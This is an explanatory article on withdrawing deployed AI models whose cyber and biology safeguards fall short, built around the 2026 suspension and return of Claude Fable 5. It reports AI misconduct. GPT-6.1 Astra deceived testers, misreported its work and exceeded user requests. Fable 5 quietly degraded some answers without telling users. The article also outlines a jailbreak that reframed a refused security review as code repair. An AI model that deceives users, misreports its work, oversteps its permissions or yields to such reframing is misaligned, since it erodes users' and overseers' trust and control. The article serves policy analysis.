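# Whether deployed AI models should be withdrawn when their safeguards against cyber and biological misuse fall short

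## What consumer safeguards are and how a model can be withdrawn

Consumer safeguards are the measures an AI developer uses to keep ordinary, unvetted users from getting a model's help with serious harm, mainly attacks on computer systems and the making of biological or chemical weapons. They matter most once a model is deployed, meaning that people outside the developer can use it through an app, through a programming interface (which lets other companies' software send it requests) or by downloading it. If the safeguards turn out to be too weak, the developer can repair them while the model stays in service, restrict who may use the model and for what, or withdraw it, which means ending access temporarily or permanently. A government may also impose one of these responses. In June 2026 a US government order took Claude Fable 5 offline, at that point the most capable model that the American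 company Anthropic had offered to the general public. People who agree that the risk is real still disagree about the right response, and much of that disagreement stems from how the safeguards work.

### Skills that serve both sides

Safeguards are hard to build for computer security because the dangerous skills are mostly the same as the useful ones. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An engineer has to find a vulnerability before repairing it, and will often write an exploit to prove that the flaw is serious. An attacker does the same work but uses the exploit instead of reporting the flaw. As Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) points out, a system that helps defenders discover vulnerabilities, analyze malware and patch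 software could also help an attacker find and exploit weaknesses faster. A request to find the flaw in a page of code can be worded the same way whether it comes from an engineer or an attacker, with no sign of who owns the code or what the person plans to do next.

Publicly known flaws are dangerous too, because attackers can use them until every owner installs the fix. Anthropic found in testing that Mythos, the model class that includes Fable 5, took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

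In biology, useful and harmful work can share materials as well as methods. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who wants to build a weapon can therefore present the work as ordinary research, and Anthropic expects sophisticated actors to do so.

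Tests of the models also show this overlap. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said it had asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a simple virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. That skill would be useful both to gene therapists and to someone trying to design a dangerous virus. It is still far from enough to make a weapon, because shell assembly is, according to Anthropic, the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

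Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of doing harm, compared with the tools that person would otherwise have. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives little or no uplift. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of its new model, places the model below the threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift.

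### The layers, with Claude Fable 5 as the example

Fable 5 is a good example because Anthropic released the same model twice. On 9 June 2026 it launched Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in a program called Project Glasswing. The two have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it can do. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 has some of them lifted. Anthropic considers the two effectively equal in performance in sessions where the extra safeguards never trigger. A user who gets past Fable 5's safeguards therefore reaches something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

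The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further to decline certain requests. OpenAI lists these trained refusals first among its defenses, ahead of classifiers, later detection and the disruption of attackers. Refusals are stored in the model's weights, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share them, and Anthropic found that the two respond in broadly similar ways to prompts that touch its usage policy. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that the usual method, training on human feedback, only steers the model away from dangerous outputs and does not directly remove the underlying capability. A clever enough prompt may therefore still produce those outputs.

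The next layer is therefore a separate system. A misuse classifier is a second AI model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content and prevents the main model from responding. Anthropic's launch announcement lists three areas that Fable 5's new classifiers cover:

- **Cybersecurity.** The classifiers cover exploits and also the other steps of an intrusion, such as scouting a target and moving from one compromised machine to the next.
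- **Biology and chemistry.** Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5 the company covered most of both sciences, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at real scientific tasks.
- **Distillation.** This is the practice of training a rival model on the answers of an existing one. Anthropic's concern is that the copy would have nearly the same abilities and might circulate without safeguards.

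The system card adds a fourth area, the development of frontier AI models, which has more to do with the pace of the field than with ordinary misuse. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 at launch gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling the user. Developers and researchers objected sharply, and within days Anthropic switched to the visible treatment it used for the other areas.

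A classifier can make two kinds of error, blocking a harmless request (a false positive) or letting a dangerous one through (a false negative). Both are hard to avoid because harmless and harmful requests can be very similar, and developers can reduce one kind by accepting more of the other. Anthropic first set its classifier to block almost all biology questions, including many that were almost certainly benign, because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. It then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content. It took comments from experts, retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules, and checked that it still caught harmful material. The new version, announced on 7 August 2026, cut biology-related interruptions by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Questions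 about lab results or symptoms now mostly go through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still blocked. Anthropic has also changed its cybersecurity safeguards. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, it said that the model would allow some searching for vulnerabilities but otherwise block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5. Because safeguards change in these ways, a judgment that they are adequate or inadequate applies only to the version assessed.

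When a classifier flags a request, the traditional outcome is a refusal. Fable 5 instead falls back to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user, though it can also be set to refuse outright. Opus 4.8 is meant to answer a student's chemistry question well enough while lacking the ability to carry out the most dangerous tasks. Anthropic's tests support this for cybersecurity, where Fable 5 with its classifiers running scored about as well as Opus 4.8. Fallbacks also make false positives less disruptive, so the developer can set the classifiers more broadly than users would otherwise tolerate. Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a programmer who never touched security might not notice the safeguards at all, while a working biologist would have met them constantly. The protection depends on how much less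 capable the fallback model is, and that model changes over time. By August, blocked biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5.

Classifiers and fallbacks work mainly on the current exchange, so an attacker may evade them by splitting a project into many requests that each look harmless, or by spreading it over several accounts. Account monitoring is meant to catch such attempts. The developer searches its records for suspicious patterns, often after the conversations have ended, and closes the accounts responsible. OpenAI calls this "offline detection and threat disruption". But a banned person can open a new account unless the developer verifies identities. O'Brien and colleagues add that people who reach a model through another company's product are harder to identify than paying customers, and that finding them may require the companies to share data.

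The last layer is data retention, which gives Anthropic records to monitor. With Fable 5, the company began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It wants the records so that it can spot new attacks, especially those that run across many requests, and find false positives. It has promised not to train new models on the records, to log every time a person looks at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. Business customers must accept this retention even if they never send a suspicious request.

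All five layers are defenses against jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and a narrow one works only in particular cases. The difference matters a good deal for withdrawal, because a person with a universal jailbreak can get most of the help the model would give without safeguards, and can share the method with others. A narrow jailbreak may yield only one answer, and its seriousness depends on whether that answer was available elsewhere. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that ruling out universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, even though outside testers had not yet completed one. Its stated goal was to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. By that standard, a successful jailbreak does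 not by itself show that the safeguards have failed. That also depends on how long the jailbreak took to find, how wide a range of requests it works on and whether the developer noticed it.

### What a developer can do after release

O'Brien and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, proposed that developers prepare a graded set of responses for models already on the market. They called these responses "deployment corrections" and borrowed much of the approach from cybersecurity, where companies plan for intrusions before they occur. They started from the premise that checks before release will miss some problems. Testers cannot anticipate every use, and a model can become more dangerous after release without any change to its weights, for instance when users connect it to new tools or build software that lets it act on its own.

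They sorted the corrections into five categories: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. People debating withdrawal tend to use a slightly different list, ordered from mildest to most drastic. The two lists correspond roughly as follows.

| Step | Corresponding measures in O'Brien and colleagues | What the developer needs |
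|---|---|---|
| Patching | Filtering outputs; training a dangerous capability out of the model | The ability to retrain a classifier or model and replace the version in service |
| Limiting functions | Shorter memory within a conversation; no custom training; no access to outside tools; caps on requests per hour | Control over the software through which requests reach the model |
| Limiting users | Blocking named users or groups; admitting only an approved list | Reliable knowledge of who the users are |
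| Suspension | Removal from the market; no return until an independent review approves it | Control over every server that runs the model, including those of partners |
| Permanent removal | Decommissioning, with destruction of the model and associated data | Control over every copy of the weights |

When a developer patches a safeguard, customers keep the product but have to trust that the repair will come soon enough. Anthropic's August update is an example of the procedure, although in that case the company was loosening a classifier that had been too strict. Tightening a classifier can presumably go faster if the developer blocks a wider range of requests and accepts more false positives, but a precise repair takes longer.

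Limits on functions can target the dangerous ability itself. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it kept the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra was the first model to reach the level that OpenAI calls "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Caps on the number of requests reduce the scale of misuse but don't change what kinds of misuse are possible. O'Brien and colleagues suggest caps for problems such as mass-produced misinformation, and filters for dangerous biological designs, where a single answer could be enough to cause harm.

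Limiting users helps in an emergency, because a developer that already keeps a list of approved customers can cut off everyone else without cutting off, for example, a hospital. Trusted access programs, which give vetted users a version with some safeguards lifted, rely on the same kind of list.

A developer can suspend a model temporarily and restore it after improving its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which users of a leaked model find ways around the filters on a stronger model faster than its developer can fix them. The stronger model begins to give out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping access open for approved customers but decides against it because attackers might break into their accounts. It removes all access, trains its detection systems against the leaked model, tests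 the result and restores service. The real precedents they could cite in 2023 were much smaller. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models once many businesses depended on them.

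Every step in the table depends on the developer controlling, or at least being able to direct, the computers that run the model. The developer lacks that control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and have a complete working copy. They can leave out the misuse classifiers, which are separate programs, and can undo the refusal training with further training. The developer has no account to close, request records to search or server to switch off. It can take down the download page, but this affects only people who have not yet made a copy. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models from their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" on them. The same problem arises if a closed model's weights are stolen or leaked, so O'Brien and colleagues also urged developers to be careful about partners who hold copies.

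### Withdrawing a model and withholding one

Withdrawal, which applies to a model that people already use, should be distinguished from withholding, which means not releasing a model in the first place. Ray (2026) reported an example of withholding in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October to succeed GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex.

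OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own conduct. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to the user. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in testing the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It would also go beyond the original request without checking with the user. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Jain on the trade-off involved. Developers want a model that keeps working when a task "hits friction" but also stays within its permissions. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at persisting, an improvement on what OpenAI calls laziness, but it did not meet the bar for staying within its permissions.

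Consumer safeguards against misuse would not have solved this problem. A misuse classifier checks for dangerous content, and it may find nothing to flag when a user asks for something harmless and the model oversteps its permissions to get it done. OpenAI uses other tools for that, such as a monitoring system on GPT-6 Astra that, according to Campus Technology, inspects the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is operating outside the user's instructions. The decision also disrupted customers less than a withdrawal would have, since none of them had yet built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra. So the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the misuse safeguards on a released model failed.

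Kobie mentions an earlier case that is more relevant here. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of the Mythos class, to the public because it was worried about misuse, and gave access only to approved organizations. Anthropic said it hoped to offer the same level of capability to all its users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. By June it had concluded that its safeguards were good enough, and it released Fable 5.

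## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on the evening of Friday, 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, because of an export control order from the US Commerce Department. It restored the model on 1 July. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. The company, officials and reporters agree on most of the dates but disagree about how serious the discovery behind the order was. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by because the most important documents are still private.

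### From release to shutdown

The government knew that Fable 5 was coming. Anthropic says US officials helped test its safeguards in the weeks before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had given notice of the release several times and that nobody in government had objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the deployment. The claim of approval comes only from the company's side, but if it is right, officials reversed themselves within days.

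The government was also trying out a new policy. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several people as saying that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case.

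Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already poor. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed the military to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The two sides also quarreled over who had access to Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the June order. The White House said it had learned that an organization abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

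The immediate trigger came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to give the kind of help with software flaws that its safeguards were supposed to block. On the evening of Thursday, 11 June, Amazon called administration officials and shared a report on the finding. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

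The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a national security threat that the caller did not explain. The two sides also disagree about whether Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was easy to reach. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic replied that there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Amodei spoke with officials that day and argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things, but he did not persuade them. President Trump approved the decision, according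 to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

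Lutnick's order did not bar American citizens from either model. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone to be sure of excluding every foreigner. Mythos 5 went offline too, although only a small number of approved organizations had it. Anthropic gave the same reason for both models, probably because a list of customer organizations does not show the nationality of each employee who logs in. If the Anthropic source is right about the 1 p.m. call, the breadth of the shutdown was not simply an accident of drafting, because officials had asked for the complete removal of both models four hours before they sent the narrower order.

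### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest public description of the Amazon research comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organizations handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic had sent her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published on 14 June, that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper.

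According to Moussouris, the researchers gave several Claude models open-source programs with publicly cataloged flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary code repair. They then turned its answers into scripts that test whether a repair works, which took several manual steps.

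Moussouris denied that this was a bypass of the guardrails. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argued that Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to do this without making it worse at repairing software. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). However, she was not neutral on the policy, because she was one of more than 80 security executives and experts who signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. By her own account, her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so their signatures show how much they valued the models for defense but add no evidence about the finding.

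Anthropic first responded on the night of the shutdown with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It objected to recalling a product over such a narrow jailbreak.

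Anthropic published more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks. It had tested less capable models on the same vulnerabilities and found that several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify them. The company also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a fact missing from its first statement. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

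Anthropic explained the lapse by saying that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Some jailbreaks unlock only requests within the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous, while more serious ones unlock the harmful tasks beyond it. Anthropic placed the Amazon technique in the margin and described what it unlocked as routine defensive work.

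Moussouris, the company's best-known defender, says there was no bypass, while Anthropic's later post describes a minor one. Anthropic's description seems better, because Fable 5 refused a request and then gave related help when the researchers reworded it. The label matters less than how much the same technique could have helped an attacker with more difficult targets. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report gave no uplift over other available models. But it does not establish that the technique would have failed on software whose flaws nobody had yet found, which is where a Mythos-class model should have its largest advantage. Known and planted flaws are reasonable to use in a test because the testers can check the answers, but they are also the flaws that weaker models are most likely to find.

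### The government's reasons

Officials thought the finding was much more serious. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 June that they heard Anthropic's argument about other models and still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that were true, the case for an emergency response would be strong, because Anthropic had itself judged that model too dangerous to offer to the public without safeguards, as Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* also says. But nothing in Moussouris's description of the Amazon paper comes close to full access, and neither Axios nor Fox Business names the other five companies or describes what they found.

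David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the most detailed public version of the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had declined when officials asked him to fix the problem or take the model down. He said the administration had then imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He also said a bypass could not be minor if it let people operate a cyberweapon.

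In the government's telling, Anthropic's attitude mattered as much as the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. According to a summary of Politico's reporting by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an official called the controls a "last resort" after hours of begging. The source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. Both sides may be describing the same conversations. If Anthropic questioned the 90-minute deadline because it had not seen the evidence, the officials who set the deadline may well have taken that as a refusal.

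Lutnick's letter had a different emphasis. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, NewsTimes, 2026). The reports are consistent because Lutnick named a danger and the laws that let him act on it, but presented no evidence that Fable 5 posed that danger. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

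By the following week, officials had stopped debating severity. They told WIRED's Inner Loop that the National Security Agency had concluded that Fable 5's guardrails could be disabled, and that Anthropic would have to address the vulnerabilities before releasing the model again. Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks would succeed, so the existence of one was not in dispute. The significance of the agency's finding depends largely on whether it had found a broad method or only confirmed a narrow one, and officials did not publish its analysis.

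Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the department that tests AI models. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is in tension with Kessler's testimony, but it is only Anthropic's report of the researchers' opinion, and the company does not say whether they had formed it by 12 June.

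The White House may also have had a motive that had little to do with jailbreaks. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If this was a motive, a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have addressed it, because the concern was about who had access to Mythos, a different and restricted model. In comments to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order, pointing to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic and its willingness to loosen other export controls. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

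Neither the Amazon report nor any government assessment of the jailbreak appears to have been published. The available evidence only weakly supports the claim that Fable 5's safeguards had failed dangerously. Officials may have better evidence, but they have asked the public to accept it without seeing it.

### The return in two stages

Talks began immediately, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, 15 June. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also attended. Anthropic said again that the jailbreak's effects were minimal, but officials said they still wanted a fix.

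The first relaxation came on 26 June and applied only to Mythos 5. In a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress." His department had considered "diversion risks," the risks of a model reaching someone other than its intended user, and he had found the safeguards appropriate. Organizations on an attached list could again use Mythos 5 without a license, and the exemption explicitly covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the recipients as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had answered the concerns about jailbreaking.

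Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Judged only by what each model would do for a user with access, Fable 5 was the safer one to restore. But Lutnick could name every organization that would receive Mythos 5, which he could not do for Fable 5, a product open to anyone. At this stage the government relied more on knowing the users than on the classifiers.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own platforms the next day, and the model returned to Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services soon afterward. Mythos 5 was available to the approved US organizations, while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its other US and foreign partners.

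Lutnick attached conditions. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks in the models, tell the government about any malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As reporters have described them, these terms contain no measurable standard for the safeguards, which leaves the department wide discretion over what would count as a breach.

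### The new classifier and the other changes

The main technical change was an additional misuse classifier. Anthropic worked with the government to train it to recognize and block the behavior described in the Amazon report. Amazon's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, also worked on the improvements, according to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by Amy Herzog, security chief of Amazon's cloud business. Flagged requests still fall back to Opus 4.8.

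Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only one technique, which the company already knew about and had trained the classifier to catch, so it does not measure how hard Fable 5 is to jailbreak in general. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it tested or how widely its testers varied the wording. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That probably overstates the danger, since account monitoring should flag someone who triggers the classifier dozens of times. Anthropic adds that in the few cases that get past the classifier, the information is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

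The company acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more, and promised to refine it over time. Moussouris had predicted the extra flagging before the controls ended. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she called the return mostly good news but complained that Fable 5 now handed defensive tasks to a weaker model. Within days, some users also reported that the model had become worse at coding.

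If, as Anthropic says, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that other models do freely, then the classifier Anthropic used to block it made the public very little safer and mainly served to satisfy the government. If the officials were right about the danger, the classifier was worth much more, but blocking one reported technique was a rather narrow response. Herzog took a position between these, writing that the latest guardrails further reduce the risk of misuse and that Fable 5 does not give adversaries significant new security capabilities. Amazon sells access to Fable 5, so it had a commercial reason to be reassuring, although its willingness to report the problem counts in its favor.

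Most of the other changes concern how Anthropic will handle future jailbreaks. The company promised designated government partners expanded early access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test both the models and their safeguards before a broad release. Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, which government researchers can then test independently. It is forming a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic and the government had no agreed version of any of these measures on 12 June, when they had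 only minutes to argue about severity.

### How fast and how broad the withdrawal was

Anthropic cut off users less than five hours after receiving the letter and about a day after Amazon's call. It could act that fast because it still controlled access to both models. Restoring access took much longer, as the following table shows.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
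|---|---|---|
| 9 June to the evening of 12 June | The general public | A small group of approved partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organizations on the government's list, once Anthropic had reconnected them |
| From 1 July | The general public, with the added classifier | Approved US organizations, with wider access under negotiation |

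Nobody had defined in advance what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, so the two sides had to negotiate the standard as well as the repair. The order was lifted after 18 days, but Anthropic has not said when the new classifier was ready, so it is unclear how much of that time went into the repair. The 18 days are therefore a poor estimate of how long the next safeguard repair would take.

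Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The withdrawal cut off all of them, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. Security teams also lost access to Mythos 5, which they were using to find and repair flaws. Politicians abroad noticed how little say they had. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch."

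The order covered a narrow range of products. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed in service throughout, and the order did not affect GPT-5.5 or any other company's model. An administration official told Axios that these models were not national security threats because they did not exceed Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. OpenAI soon faced a similar demand, this time before the model's public release. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI said that it had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners.

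## The case for withdrawing a model whose safeguards fall short

The case for withdrawal does not depend on whether officials were right about Fable 5 in June. In its general form it consists of four claims and a conclusion:

1. The model gives serious uplift to someone planning a major cyberattack or a biological weapon.
2. Only the model's safeguards keep that uplift from the public.
3. The safeguards do not hold.
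4. The possible harm is very large, and nobody could undo it.

Therefore, access should stop until the safeguards hold.

This is a precautionary argument for acting before anyone has shown that an attack is under way. Opponents can dispute any of the claims, or accept them all and deny that the conclusion follows. The claims also differ in strength between biology and computer security, although people often discuss the two together.

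### Uplift and the barriers to using it

The easiest objection to raise is doubt about uplift, or how much a model would help someone cause harm. Developers cannot have volunteers build a real weapon, so they measure this with substitutes such as quizzes and written plans. Anthropic's own assessment of Fable 5's biological skills was hesitant.

Supporters of withdrawal can reply that doubt about a model's safety should count against it. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's published rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangers, applied this principle. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply stronger safeguards. This approach produces false alarms, and Anthropic accepted that it might spend a substantial period applying those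 safeguards to models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

A better objection is that rival models may offer the same help, so withdrawing one model would achieve little. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to judge that releasing a model adds little risk if other public models are about as capable and have weaker safeguards. Anthropic (2023) took the opposite position in a footnote to the first version of its policy. It measured a model's danger against sources such as search engines and textbooks, and left out other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom."

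Suppose three companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change little, because attackers would move to the other two. If all three keep selling for this reason, attackers keep a degree of uplift that no company could have justified introducing on its own. Google DeepMind recognizes part of this problem when it notes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Google DeepMind's comparison with rivals better predicts what a single withdrawal would achieve, but Anthropic's footnote is a better rule for the industry as a whole. A company whose model is well ahead of the rest can use the comparison only for tasks that weaker models can also do.

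Anthropic made a comparison of this sort in June 2026, when it played down the Amazon finding by pointing to what other companies' models could do. This was not quite a reversal, because the 2023 footnote concerned catastrophic risk and Anthropic was arguing in June that the help in question was routine.

An attacker with a correct biological protocol still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Meta takes this into account in its policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If a Meta model seemed to make a catastrophic attack possible, the company would pause development and investigate whether other barriers remained. If they did, it would reassess the model's risk level.

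Supporters of withdrawal reply that those barriers existed before the model, and that a measure of uplift already accounts for them. If a barrier stops an attacker with or without the model, a fair test will show no uplift. The claim that only safeguards separate the public from the uplift is close to true by construction for Fable 5, since Mythos 5 has the same weights and fewer safeguards. Physical barriers probably do make biological attacks much rarer, but someone attacking computers faces hardly any of them.

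### Failed safeguards and permanent harm

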